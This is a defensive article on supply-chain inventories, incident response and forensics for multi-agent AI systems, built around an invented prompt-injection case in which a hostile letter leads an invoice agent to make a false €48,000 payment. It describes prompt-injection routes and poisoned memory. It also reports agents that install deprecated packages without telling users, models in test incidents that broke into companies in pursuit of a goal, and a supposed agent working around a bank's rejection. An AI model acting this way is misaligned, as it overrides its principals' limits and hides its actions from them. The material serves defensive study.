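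The security company Glow described a group of MCP servers that most inventories would miss. Its researchers read transcripts of sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested an abandoned server. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, a developer might ask for a GitHub server and receive an old example from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own. In 98% of the sessions Glow read, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from its training data. The figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, because Glow looked only at sessions that involved an abandoned server.

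Glow found four serious flaws in these servers. The worst is in one that controls a web browser, and it lets a prompt injection make the agent run any command on the machine. The maintainers archived the code in May 2025 and won't repair the archived copy. The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, although many of those may be repeat downloads by the same machines.

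An ordinary inventory would fail to flag these servers for two reasons. Agents start them with npx, a command that downloads and runs a JavaScript package without adding it to the project's list of dependencies, so an inventory generated from that list would omit them. Even if someone added the servers by hand, scanners wouldn't flag them, because scanners match components to known flaws using public identifiers called CVE numbers, and these flaws have none. The inventory would also need to record whether each server is still maintained, and someone would have to act on that information. In one session, the agent looked up a package, learned that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

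A server hosted by someone else is even harder to record. The invoice company could list the server's address, its operator and a hash of its tool descriptions, but not a hash of the code, which the operator can change at any time.

Researchers have proposed several ways to extend the inventory to agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that adds system prompts, MCP servers and the initial contents of memory, but provides no tool to produce one. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) would record each tool's description, risky parameters and any approval step, because these affect what the agent does. For skills, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) puts the content hash, permissions, dependencies and known flaws into a CycloneDX file, which existing security software can read.

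Two other papers propose ways to collect the information. *AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent's source code to work out which agents can call which tools and what protects the dangerous ones. For example, it could show that only the payments agent can reach the bank server, but it can't list a server that the agent chooses while running. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) would update the inventory by watching what the program loads as it runs. This would record components added after launch, but only once they are running.

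A simpler option is for the invoice company to block every MCP server that isn't in the AIBOM. Many agent programs can run a check before each command, and Glow recommends using this feature to block deprecated servers. The same feature could block unlisted ones. Employees would have to wait for approval before using a new server, but the AIBOM would be much closer to complete. The check has to cover every way of starting a server, and it can't detect changes inside a remote server.

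### Cost, secrecy and use

Friedman and Leiserson argue for wide adoption of AIBOMs in a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he knows the practical problems well, but he is also an advocate. They expect AIBOMs to help companies respond faster to newly discovered flaws. They also argue that if buyers can see which suppliers use poorly sourced models and data, suppliers have a reason to choose better ones.

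The first doubt is about the work and expense of maintaining an AIBOM. Somebody has to update the inventory whenever a model, dataset or package changes, and Vandendriessche and colleagues describe the manual work as a significant barrier even for ordinary SBOMs. They cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with SBOMs. Software can do much of the work for packages, but the Hugging Face study shows that it can extract little information about models. Suppliers also face extra costs if every customer asks for different fields, so Friedman and Leiserson want an agreed minimum set before governments make AIBOMs compulsory.

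Secrecy may be harder to overcome. Many of the largest AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret, so the details will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields and have suppliers mark them as "known unknowns". This is better than leaving them out, because a buyer can see what the supplier doesn't know or won't disclose. It is unlikely to persuade a leading AI company to reveal more while customers have few alternatives. An attacker could also use an inventory to choose which package to compromise, so a company may reasonably share its own only with customers and regulators.

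The third doubt is whether anyone will use the records. Both the G7 Working Group and Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory by itself does little for security. Software has to compare it with new warnings, and somebody has to act on the matches. A file that a supplier produces once for a contract and never updates could even do harm if a responder searches it, finds nothing and stops looking.

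Friedman and Leiserson's most practical proposal avoids part of this problem. Before requiring suppliers to hand over AIBOMs, customers and governments could require them to know what is in their products and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software, but doesn't prescribe the inventory's format. This approach costs less and protects trade secrets, but customers have to trust that the records exist. Friedman and Leiserson rely on contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification to deter lying. They see the approach as a step toward compulsory AIBOMs.

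The invoice company can use the same approach with its own suppliers. Friedman and Leiserson's template contract language covers models, datasets, tools and services as well as software, and requires records good enough to assess new risks promptly. The company could ask its hosted model's provider to accept such a clause and to announce model changes in advance. A large provider might refuse, but the developer of the supplier-records server probably has more reason to agree.

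## What should responders do when an agent is compromised?

An AI bill of materials can help responders find a bad component, but when an agent does something harmful, they often don't yet know whether a component caused it. They have to limit the damage first and keep enough evidence to find the cause later.

A response normally goes through detection, containment, eradication, recovery and review. In NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), containment means preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication removes whatever would let the attacker back in, such as malware, breached accounts and unrepaired flaws. Recovery restores normal operation, and in the review responders look for improvements. With an agent, every stage has to cover stored text as well as software, because one false sentence in the agent's memory can restart the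 attack.

An attack on an agent may not set off any alarm. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *When the Playbook Breaks*, point out that a manipulated chatbot's reply looks like any other successful request at the network level. They suggest watching for unusual sequences of tool calls. A burst of refusals followed by a completed request is another warning sign, because an attacker may have found wording that works. Responders may also learn of an attack from outsiders, such as a supplier who asks why an invoice is still unpaid.

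### Five causes of the same payment

Suppose the invoice company discovers that €48,000 has gone to an unknown account. The payment could have at least five causes, and each tends to leave different early evidence.

| Cause | Early evidence | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile input | The account number is in a document or tool result that the agent read before paying | The supplier may have made an honest mistake |
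| Compromised component | A package in the inventory matches a public warning, or a file's hash has changed | The component may have had nothing to do with this payment |
| Stolen credentials | The bank received an order that the agents' log doesn't contain | Malware may have deleted the log entry |
| Model error | The number is in no document, or belongs to another supplier | Someone may have deleted the document |
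| The agent's pursuit of a goal | The agent ran into a limit and looked for a way around it, although no outside text told it to | An older entry in its memory may have prompted it |

The last cause can arise without an attacker. In the 2026 test incidents, models broke into real companies while looking for the hidden data they had been told to find. A planner agent told to clear every overdue invoice might similarly try a second account number after the bank server rejected the first.

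A compromise can also have several causes, as when a malicious package steals a key that an attacker later uses. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) lists signs that distinguish an AI compromise from an ordinary cyber compromise, but it lists a changed model hash under both. Responders should treat their first explanation as a guess and keep looking for evidence against it.

Fortunately, the most urgent steps don't depend on the answer. Stopping further payments, cutting the agents' outside connections and copying their records are sensible in all five cases. Other steps that seem natural can make things worse:

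- **Restarting the agent.** If a malicious package has installed a start-up file, as in the agent-framework attack, every start of Python runs the malware again. StepSecurity, quoted by Help Net Security, advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python or pip.
- **Creating new keys on the suspect machine.** Malware that stole the old keys can steal these too.
- **Asking the agent what happened.** The question and answer may enter its memory, and its account may be wrong.
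- **Deleting the suspicious document.** It is evidence, and copies of its contents may remain elsewhere.

### What to stop first

Responders should first disable the tools that can do the most harm, such as those that make payments, send email, delete records or run code. They should do this at the server or at the bank, because telling the agent to stop may fail if it is following someone else's instructions.

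Shutting down the whole system is safe but expensive if the business depends on it. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing and testing several levels of containment for each system, so that staff can cut an agent off from one data source or tool within minutes. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests switching a misused agent to read-only tools and choosing measures that staff can reverse. An agent with read-only access can still read confidential contracts and could leak them through a reply or a web request, so responders also need to block its outgoing connections.

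After suspending the tools, responders revoke the agent's credentials and end its live sessions. They then stop queued and delegated tasks, make the memory and knowledge base read-only, and copy any data that could disappear. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives much the same order: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues and take snapshots of the sandboxes.

When a payments agent is compromised, responders should revoke its access to the bank before making forensic copies. The agent can send more money in seconds, while copying a large knowledge base may take hours, and revoking a key at the bank leaves the agent's memory untouched. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry initiative called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), seems to disagree, as it puts forensic copies before containment. That order is right for steps that destroy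 evidence, including two that CoSAI itself lists as containment: resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history.

Switching off a machine also destroys evidence because it erases the working memory, which may hold the only copy of the current prompt, unsaved messages and some malware. If the agents run on a virtual machine, responders can pause it and save its memory to disk. They should also ask the company that hosts the model to keep its records of the agents' requests, since it may delete them on a schedule.

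Responders sometimes let an attacker continue in a sandbox to learn more. NIST warns that delaying containment is dangerous because the attacker may gain more access, and it advises consulting lawyers first. The invoice company could instead study the hostile letter on a duplicate system with no connection to the real bank.

### Work the agent has already handed on

Stopping an agent doesn't cancel the tasks it has already delegated. If the planner has queued twelve payment orders, the payments agent will carry them out even after someone shuts the planner down. An agent at another company may be working on a delegated task without having been notified of the incident. Responders have to find and cancel each delegated task separately.

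Scheduled jobs are a similar problem, because a scheduler may start a new copy of an agent that responders have just stopped. Stored instructions can last even longer. Zhang and colleagues' worm survived restarts and spread between agents, so an agent that is disinfected while the others keep running could be reinfected.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation at the start, before anyone knows where the hostile content is. Responders should do this for every agent that has exchanged messages with the suspect agent or shares its memory.

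Responders should freeze the agent's queues instead of emptying them. A queue shows what the agent was about to do, and it may contain legitimate payments that the company still owes. Before releasing a payment, an employee should check with the bank that it hasn't already gone through. The bank may have made the payment even though its confirmation never reached the agent, and sending it again would pay the supplier twice.

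### Why changing passwords isn't enough

A program uses a password or key to prove its identity to a login service, which issues a token, a signed digital pass that lasts for a limited time. Many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, not whether the password behind it is still valid. If the login service issues a one-hour token at 14:55 and the company changes the password at 15:00, a thief can keep using the token until 15:55.

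Cloud providers can issue tokens without a password to any program that runs on an approved machine, and the agent-framework malware tried to request tokens this way. Malware on such a machine could still request new tokens after every stored secret was replaced, so responders have to isolate the machine and withdraw its permission to request them.

StepSecurity also told affected users to review the permissions of their machine identities and their federated credentials, which are rules that make one service accept identities issued by another. An attacker who adds such a rule could get back in even after the company has changed every password.

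Responders should deal with existing tokens separately, by cancelling the identity's sessions if the login service allows it. They can also remove the identity's permissions, which takes effect immediately if the receiving service checks permissions at every request. If the token itself lists its holder's permissions, the receiving service may have to block the identity until the token expires. This is another reason to disable the bank tool first, because a valid token is then of little use for making payments.

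OX Security advised treating every secret the infected machine could reach as stolen. For the invoice company, that means the keys of all three agents if the agents share a machine. The company should issue new keys from a clean computer and install them only on rebuilt machines.

### Restoring memory to a known point

Reinstalling the software or replacing the model doesn't remove poisoned memory, because an agent's memory and knowledge base are usually kept in separate databases. The agent reconnects to those databases and retrieves the same poisoned entries. *Compositional Threat Analysis* advises using a protected source known to be good to rebuild every store the agent can change, including its memory, skills, start-up instructions, tool settings and summaries.

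The letter has probably left traces in several places. The retrieval system will have split it into passages and stored an embedding of each one. The planner may have saved a note in its memory that the supplier has changed banks. If responders delete only the letter, the planner could still find the new account number in the note.

Responders can remove the bad entries or restore an older copy of everything. CoSAI's sample playbook for memory attacks has staff delete or relabel malicious records. This keeps all the legitimate entries, but it works only if staff find every bad one. Restoring a copy from before the attack also removes bad entries that nobody has noticed, but it loses several days of legitimate work. For a system that makes payments, restoring the older copy is better because the company still has the original emails and can process them again.

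In the invoice case, the company needs Sunday night's snapshot, taken before Monday's letter arrived. Wednesday's snapshot also predates the payment but contains the letter. The restoration would go like this:

1. Staff load Sunday's snapshot into an isolated copy of the system. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, so they search it for the false account number, the letter's sender and other recent changes of bank details.
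2. They rebuild the search index from the checked documents. Nobody can tell by reading an embedding whether the text behind it was false.
3. They process the emails from Monday to Thursday again, this time holding any new bank details for a phone check.
4. They leave out the notes that the agents wrote during those four days, because a note may repeat the false number without naming its source.

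If investigators later find that the attack began before the restored snapshot was taken, the company has to restore an older one. A poisoned memory entry can stay dormant for weeks, so if snapshots expire after seven days, all the remaining ones may contain it. The agents' own credentials must not be able to change or delete backups, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

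Researchers have paid little attention to restoring compromised agents. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, counted 452 safeguards in the literature, of which 14 corrected a compromised system and two dealt with recovery. The review also found 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard, 382 of which had no evaluation. Advice on restoring an agent, including the steps above, therefore rests mainly on experience with ordinary software and on reasoning about how agent memory works.

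### Tests before the agent regains its authority

A restored agent should have no power to pay until it has passed tests on a duplicate system with a simulated bank. For the invoice company, these would include:

| Test | Result needed |
|---|---|
| Search the memory, index and queues for the false account number | No matches |
| Try the old keys and tokens | The bank and the internal services reject them |
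| Compare the hashes of software, prompts and tool descriptions with trusted records | They match, or an engineer can explain each difference |
| Send Monday's letter again, along with reworded versions | The simulated ledger shows no payment to the false account |
| Process ordinary invoices | Honest suppliers receive the right amounts |
| Trace one test payment | The log shows which documents led to it |

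Engineers should run the test with Monday's letter many times. The check on account numbers is easier to test because it is ordinary code. Engineers can send unapproved numbers to the bank server without involving a model and confirm that the server refuses each one.

Tests after a repair have to cover more than the original attack. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a new prompt, a stricter filter or a different model version can change behaviour that seems unrelated, so they propose rerunning a standing set of attacks and ordinary tasks after every repair. *SoK* recommends adding the incident to that set.

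The company should then restore the agent's authority in stages. At first, the agent could read invoices and suggest payments for an employee to make. If its suggestions are reliable, it could make small payments to approved suppliers, with each one reviewed afterwards, and later return to its normal limits. The company should decide in advance what would end each stage, because staff who have been paying invoices by hand will want the agent back quickly.

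### One incident plan or two?

The three main guides differ in how much they offer a responder dealing with an agent. NIST's guide, Revision 3 of a handbook from 2012, is for organisations of every kind. NIST removed the detailed instructions from this edition because methods now change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document to cover.

OWASP published its guide in July 2025 for security staff who may know little about AI. Its most useful advice is on components. For example, if a package turns out to be malicious, responders should list every version of it in the company's development and live systems. The guide has much less on agents. Its containment and recovery steps for attacks on AI systems mostly concern prompts, model files and training data, and leave out suspending an agent's tools and cleaning its memory. Containing an incident involving agents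 comes up only as a question for teams to consider in training.

CoSAI's framework, dated October 2025, comes closest to what the invoice company needs. It gives separate containment steps for systems with memory, systems that retrieve documents and agents with tools. Its sample playbooks can be partly automated, but they need additions before a multi-agent system could rely on them. The memory playbook isolates one session and removes the hostile records, but has no step for queued tasks or for other agents that have read the same memory. If the prompt-injection playbook finds a hostile passage in a retrieved document, it filters the document and alerts the security team but leaves the agent's tools on.

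CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which announced the framework, argues that traditional playbooks weren't designed for agents. An agent can carry an attack forward by reading its own notes, and repeating the same input may not reproduce the failure. A responder trained only on stolen laptops and ransomware might rebuild the server and change the passwords, but then reconnect the agent's poisoned memory.

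*AIR* (2026) extends the case for special procedures with a framework (unrelated to the security company's fake skill) that builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into the agent's own loop. This could stop a harmful sequence of actions before anyone reads the alert. However, its protection depends on well-written rules and on the agent's reasoning, which an attacker may already have influenced. The framework could serve as an extra safeguard, but the controls at the bank and the login service should work without relying on the agent.

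OWASP and Meghnagi and colleagues favour extending existing plans, and the uncertainty about causes is a strong reason to agree with them. A company with separate plans for agents and ordinary intrusions would have to choose between them when it knows least about the incident. That choice could be hard because a thief using a stolen bank key might at first look like an agent acting in error. Both kinds of incident also need the same lawyers, managers and contacts at the bank. CoSAI's framework follows NIST's stages, so the two positions are closer in practice than the announcement suggests.

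It is probably best to have a single incident plan with a detailed supplement for each agent system. The supplement should list the agent's tools, keys, queues, data stores and backups, name who can switch off each one, and describe the tests the agent must pass before it returns to service. A short general paragraph about AI would not be enough, and responders need to practise using the supplement.

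### The €48,000 payment, hour by hour

In the invented invoice case, the payment leaves at 14:05 on Thursday. At 14:40 a bookkeeper notices an unfamiliar account number on the confirmation.

| Time | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 14:43 | The bookkeeper phones the bank's fraud line, requests a recall and asks the bank to block the payments key |
| 14:50 | An engineer disables the payment tool on the bank server and cuts the agents' outside connections |
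| 14:55 | From a clean laptop, the engineer revokes the agents' other keys and ends their sessions |
| 15:05 | The team freezes eleven waiting payment orders and turns off scheduled jobs |
| 15:15 | The team makes the knowledge base and memory read-only, pauses the agents' machines and copies everything |
| 15:45 | A search of the copies finds the false account number in Monday's letter |
| 16:15 | An employee phones the real supplier on the number already on file, and the supplier denies changing banks |
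| 16:30 | Staff check every payment since Monday and begin paying urgent invoices by hand |
| Friday | Engineers rebuild the machines, restore Sunday's snapshot to an isolated copy and add the check on account numbers |
| Monday | The agents pass their tests and return without the power to pay |
| Following weeks | The company restores payment authority in stages |

The call to the bank comes before any technical work because a thief can move the money within minutes. A recall is only a request, but the receiving bank may be able to freeze the money if it is still in the account. The engineer doesn't wait for the bank's answer because a recall doesn't stop the eleven waiting orders. The company still owes the real supplier €48,000, and an employee should pay that invoice by hand after checking the account.

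By 15:45, hostile input is the most likely cause. The bank's record matches a tool call in the payments agent's log, which makes a stolen key less likely, and the inventory contains no component with a public warning. The team still rebuilds the machines, because neither finding rules out unreported malware. The team also asks what the agents could have reached, as Meghnagi and colleagues recommend. The planner could read every supplier's contract, so the team searches the outgoing mail for leaked terms and asks a lawyer whether the company has to notify anyone.

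CoSAI suggests holding the review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Reviewers should ask why the bank server accepted an account that no employee had approved, why the reader could store new bank details without a check, and why a person took 35 minutes to notice. "The model acted on a false letter" would be a poor finding, because another model might act on another false letter. NIST advises sharing lessons as soon as they emerge, and the engineers had already added the missing account check on Friday, before the agents went back to work.

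## What evidence does an agent leave, and how is the point of entry found?

By 15:45 on the Thursday of the invented payment, the invoice company had found the false account number in Monday's letter, which made the letter the main suspected cause. Investigators still have to establish whether the planner agent read the letter before ordering the payment, whether the letter affected that order, and how it got into the knowledge base, and no single record covers all three.

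### What each record can show

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory log (an agent's observations, tool calls and results in order) | What the agent read and did | Which function in the program brought a text in, or why the model chose an action |
| Tool-server log | That a call arrived, with its arguments and result | What the model had read before the call |
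| Model provider's records | Which model answered and when, and perhaps the full request | Whether the tool call that followed succeeded |
| Prompts and configuration versions | The instructions and tool descriptions in force at the time | Whether the model followed them |
| Memory and index snapshots | The stored text at one moment | Whether an agent read it, or what came and went between snapshots |
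| Identity log | Which credential a service accepted, and when | Whether the agent or a thief used it |
| Network log | Which addresses a machine contacted, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted traffic |

Two matching records are most convincing when the same attacker couldn't have changed both. Malware on the agents' machine could rewrite the trajectory log but not the bank's record of the payment. A missing entry proves little unless investigators know the software would have logged the event.

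Investigators should work on copies, and record each copy's hash, who made it, when and from which machine.

### Why an agent's explanation doesn't prove the cause

Suppose the planner's log contains the sentence "The supplier has updated its bank details, so I will use the new account." The log is good evidence that the model generated those words before the payment, but much weaker evidence that they describe why it chose the account. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation can be plausible even if something else in the prompt determined the action. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because it has to work out an answer from the log, as an outside reader would. Anthropic made a related mistake with its 2026 test incidents when it at first relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

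A human reader of the log faces a similar problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. In a public set of 24,000 agent safety tests that they analysed, responses from online services carried the hostile text in 85% of the successful attacks they could classify. This does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because the test designers had put the hostile text there in 85% of all the classified cases. After adjusting for the kind of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

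They propose an experiment instead, in which the investigator restores the system to a point just before the harmful action, changes one thing in the history given to the agent, and lets the agent continue. In the invoice case, the investigator would run the planner once with the letter in its prompt and once with a harmless letter of the same length.

The investigator has to keep everything else the same, including the labels on each passage. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe work by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues, who took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The share of claims that the models openly corrected rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. A rerun that pastes the letter in as a user's message could therefore give a different result from Thursday's.

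### Why a rerun may not reproduce the payment

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. The provider may also have replaced the model since the incident, and the knowledge base may have changed.

Reruns can differ even without a model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took 24 snapshots partway through simulated agent tasks and continued each one with a fixed rule in place of the model. The simulated tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one test and 20% in another. In a version where every process began from the same random seed, copies restored from one snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that position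 too, every copy matched the original.

Investigators should therefore compare a rerun with the original record, because reruns can agree with one another and all be wrong. Checking only the final outcome isn't enough, because all of these runs received the same final grade even though they differed.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed agent runs without calling a model. The runs took place in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email and other apps. When they reconstructed the original settings as closely as they could, 42 of the 71 reruns matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

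Most of the mismatches under the original settings were minor. In 25 of the 29, the first difference was in the expiry time of a login token, and at least 24 of those 25 runs still ended with the same database changes and verdict. Investigators who report that a rerun "matched" should therefore state what they compared. A live agent, unlike fixed code, might have reacted to the changed text.

With a hosted model, an exact rerun may be impossible, so investigators have to repeat the experiment and compare failure rates. If the letter fools the planner 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that it won't do so in any of 20 independent reruns. Investigators could conclude little from that result about whether the letter was to blame. They also need to know whether they are testing the same model. If the provider won't tell them, methods like those in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM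 Agents* (2026) may eventually help. The paper studies how to link observed conversations to a particular model and system prompt, including after the provider makes a change.

### What to record before an incident

Much of this evidence exists only if somebody arranged to keep it.

Investigators first need every message, tool call and memory entry from one job to carry the same job number, even when the work passes from the reader to the planner and the payments agent. Documents need identifiers too, and each passage should keep its document's identifier when the retrieval system splits the text. Otherwise investigators have to match records by time and wording.

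The log should also contain the exact input to each model call. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected full records of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and experts marked the step where each failure became inevitable. An automated investigator found the right step in 30% of cases with the full record, but in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. For an older collection of 184 failures that recorded only the agents' outputs, the researchers judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of cases. They captured the inputs with a small program, placed between the agents and the model, that recorded every request and response and required no change to the agents' code.

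For each job, the company should record the version of its AI bill of materials, the model's release name and the hash of each prompt template. It should also synchronise the clocks on all its machines. If the planner's clock ran two minutes fast, a retrieval at 14:04 would be logged at 14:06, after the payment it led to.

Finally, an attacker must not be able to rewrite the log unnoticed. One method is to include in every entry a hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of hashes from that point on, unless the attacker recalculates every later hash. To detect that, the company regularly sends the latest hash to a separate machine that the agents can't write to freely. This protects entries only after the program has written them, so malware that controls the agent can still write false ones.

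### OpenTelemetry's common format

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what programs do. Its basic record, called a span, covers one operation, such as a model call, and can link to the operation that triggered it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines fields for an agent's identifier, name, version and conversation. If all three invoice agents used these fields, an investigator could search their logs together.

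The conventions have become more useful for investigations. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 put system instructions, input messages and output messages into three fields, because recording each message as a separate event had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* isn't settled yet. Its status is "Development", and it says that existing tools that follow version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to newer conventions by default. Two agents in one system may therefore record the same fact under different names.

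The shared identifier isn't guaranteed either. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, tools should record the conversation identifier when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation themselves may add it. Without a shared identifier, calls can be hard to group, as happened in Drupal, a widely used system for building websites. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, its AI calls carried undocumented prefixes, and every program that displayed a trail of calls had to work out the grouping for itself. Developers then introduced a new prefix that none of those programs could read.

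### Privacy and cost

The full input is the most useful field for an investigator and also the most sensitive. The planner's prompts contain suppliers' contracts, bank details and employees' names, so a thief who obtains a complete log gets them all. Cai and colleagues give privacy and system load as reasons organisations often switch off complete logging of function calls. Developers also fail to log some calls because they don't expect them to matter.

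Logging full inputs takes a lot of space because each prompt repeats the one before. If an agent makes 100 model calls and the prompt grows by 2 kilobytes each time, the last prompt is 200 kilobytes, but a log of all 100 prompts is about 10 megabytes. The company can avoid most of this duplication by storing each passage once and recording which passages each call contained, in order.

Storing hashes instead of text protects privacy better, but investigators can then only check whether a letter they already have was in the prompt. Hashes of short items such as account numbers also need a secret key, because a thief could otherwise hash every possible number until one matched.

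A sensible compromise for the invoice company is to keep the three agents' full inputs for months, in case the poisoning began long before the payment, and to encrypt them and require two people to approve access. It handles few enough payments for this to be practical. A company that runs a public chatbot has far more conversations and less at stake in each, so it might reasonably keep full text only for sessions that used a sensitive tool.

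### Tracing the entry point with Origin

Investigators may use the trajectory log to find a document without learning which function call brought it in. Developers need to find that call, the compromise entry point, to add a check there. Cai and colleagues built a tool called Origin to find this entry point.

Cai and colleagues motivate their work with a case involving GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches the web and a user's own files and writes reports. A user complained that a report on Nvidia's share price contained false information. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had made an error, somebody had manipulated a web page, or somebody had poisoned the knowledge base. Cai and colleagues say the trajectory log was enough to rule out the first two. That seems to overstate what the log could show, because the log they describe contained links to the web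 pages and requests to the model provider, but not the text of either.

The analyst then used taint analysis on the source code, which marks data from a possible outside source and follows it through the program's variables without running the program. This produced 1,895 calls that might have let the hostile text in. The analyst found the code that had printed distinctive log messages and discarded calls on paths that never led there, but 1,518 remained. Checking them by hand would have taken hours, because it is hard to tell from names in the code what a call does. The call that had let the text in was named `loader.load()`, and the analyst had to trace it through several definitions to learn that it read files from the knowledge base.

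Origin adds the missing information about what each piece of code is for. It builds a graph with two layers:

- The lower layer contains the program's variables, with an arrow wherever data can flow from one to another.
- The upper layer contains its functions, which Origin sorts into groups by their role in the agent. One group receives incoming requests, another plans and acts, a third reads and writes memory or the knowledge base, and a fourth assembles prompts. A fifth holds everything else.

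Links between the layers connect each function to the variables it uses. Developers help Origin sort the functions by labeling the ones that deal directly with outside or internal sources of information. These made up between 2.4% and 8.9% of the functions in the five applications Cai and colleagues tested. Origin then uses fixed rules to spread the labels along the flow of data.

An analyst can now write queries in terms of what the agent does. In the GPT-Researcher case, the analyst asked whether data could flow from the knowledge base into a prompt, and from a prompt into an action. Origin returned 135 functions. The analyst picked the one that wrote the PDF report and the one that loaded local files, then ran a second query for the routes between them. There were four, and one matched the incident.

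Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight incidents in five open-source applications. Four were indirect prompt injections, three involved poisoned memory or knowledge bases, and one combined the two. An analyst using Origin narrowed every incident to a single entry point, which was correct each time. Five incidents took two queries each, and the three with separate poisoning and exploitation phases took four each. The first query left 6% to 36% of the variables to inspect. Building the graph took less than two minutes for each application.

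Existing analysers did worse. Joern and CodeQL failed to trace the correct route in any of the eight incidents, even when Cai and colleagues gave them the answer as a starting point. A third analyser, Pysa, found part of the route in one incident.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small test by the tool's own designers. The designers didn't time analysts working on the same incidents with and without Origin, so the time it saves is unknown. Origin also put a fair number of functions in the wrong group. For the coding assistant aider, about 30% of its assignments were wrong. Such a mistake could hide the right function from an analyst who trusts the first query.

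A route through the code shows only that data could have travelled that way, so the analyst still needs logs to establish that it did. If the program logged the arguments of the call that brought in the poisoned data, the analyst can identify the file. If it didn't, Origin at least shows the developers where to add logging for next time.

Origin's main limit is that it is for applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps. When the model chooses the next tool at run time, as in OpenClaw, investigators can't tell from the code alone which tool brought in the hostile text. One of the eight incidents involved SWE-agent, a coding agent whose model chooses tools in a loop, but Origin still succeeded because both the entry point and the damage lay outside the loop.

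The invoice system falls between the two kinds. Its code fixes the order of the agents, so Origin could probably trace the letter from the inbox to the knowledge base. It might be unable to trace what happened on Thursday, when the planner's model chose which searches to make.

### Which agent was responsible?

After finding the entry point, investigators still need to work out which agent went wrong. Researchers study that question mostly with ordinary failures, in which a group of agents gives a wrong answer without any attack. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 such failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, experts identified the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The three experts together spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15% to 30% of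 their first answers.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same mistakes. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Showing the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but accuracy was only 14.2%. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell close to zero.

Two later methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like and passes only the most unusual fifth of the steps, along with neighbouring steps, to a language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works backwards from the wrong answer to find the earlier errors that contributed to it. EMFA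 also checks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When. One part contains long logs from a single hand-designed system. The other contains logs of at most ten steps from systems assembled by a program.

| Method | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
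| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| One step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| DuoTrace with an earlier method, CORRECT | 72.4 | 31.0 | 72.2 | 58.7 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The figures for 2025 are from tests in which the model wasn't given the correct answer to the task. DuoTrace's lead may come partly from its newer language model, since the 2025 tests and EMFA both used GPT-4o. Even the best method picks the wrong step about two times in three on long logs. That accuracy may be good enough to suggest where an engineer should look first, but not to decide which supplier pays for a loss. These methods also rely on a language model to read the log, and the model can misread it.

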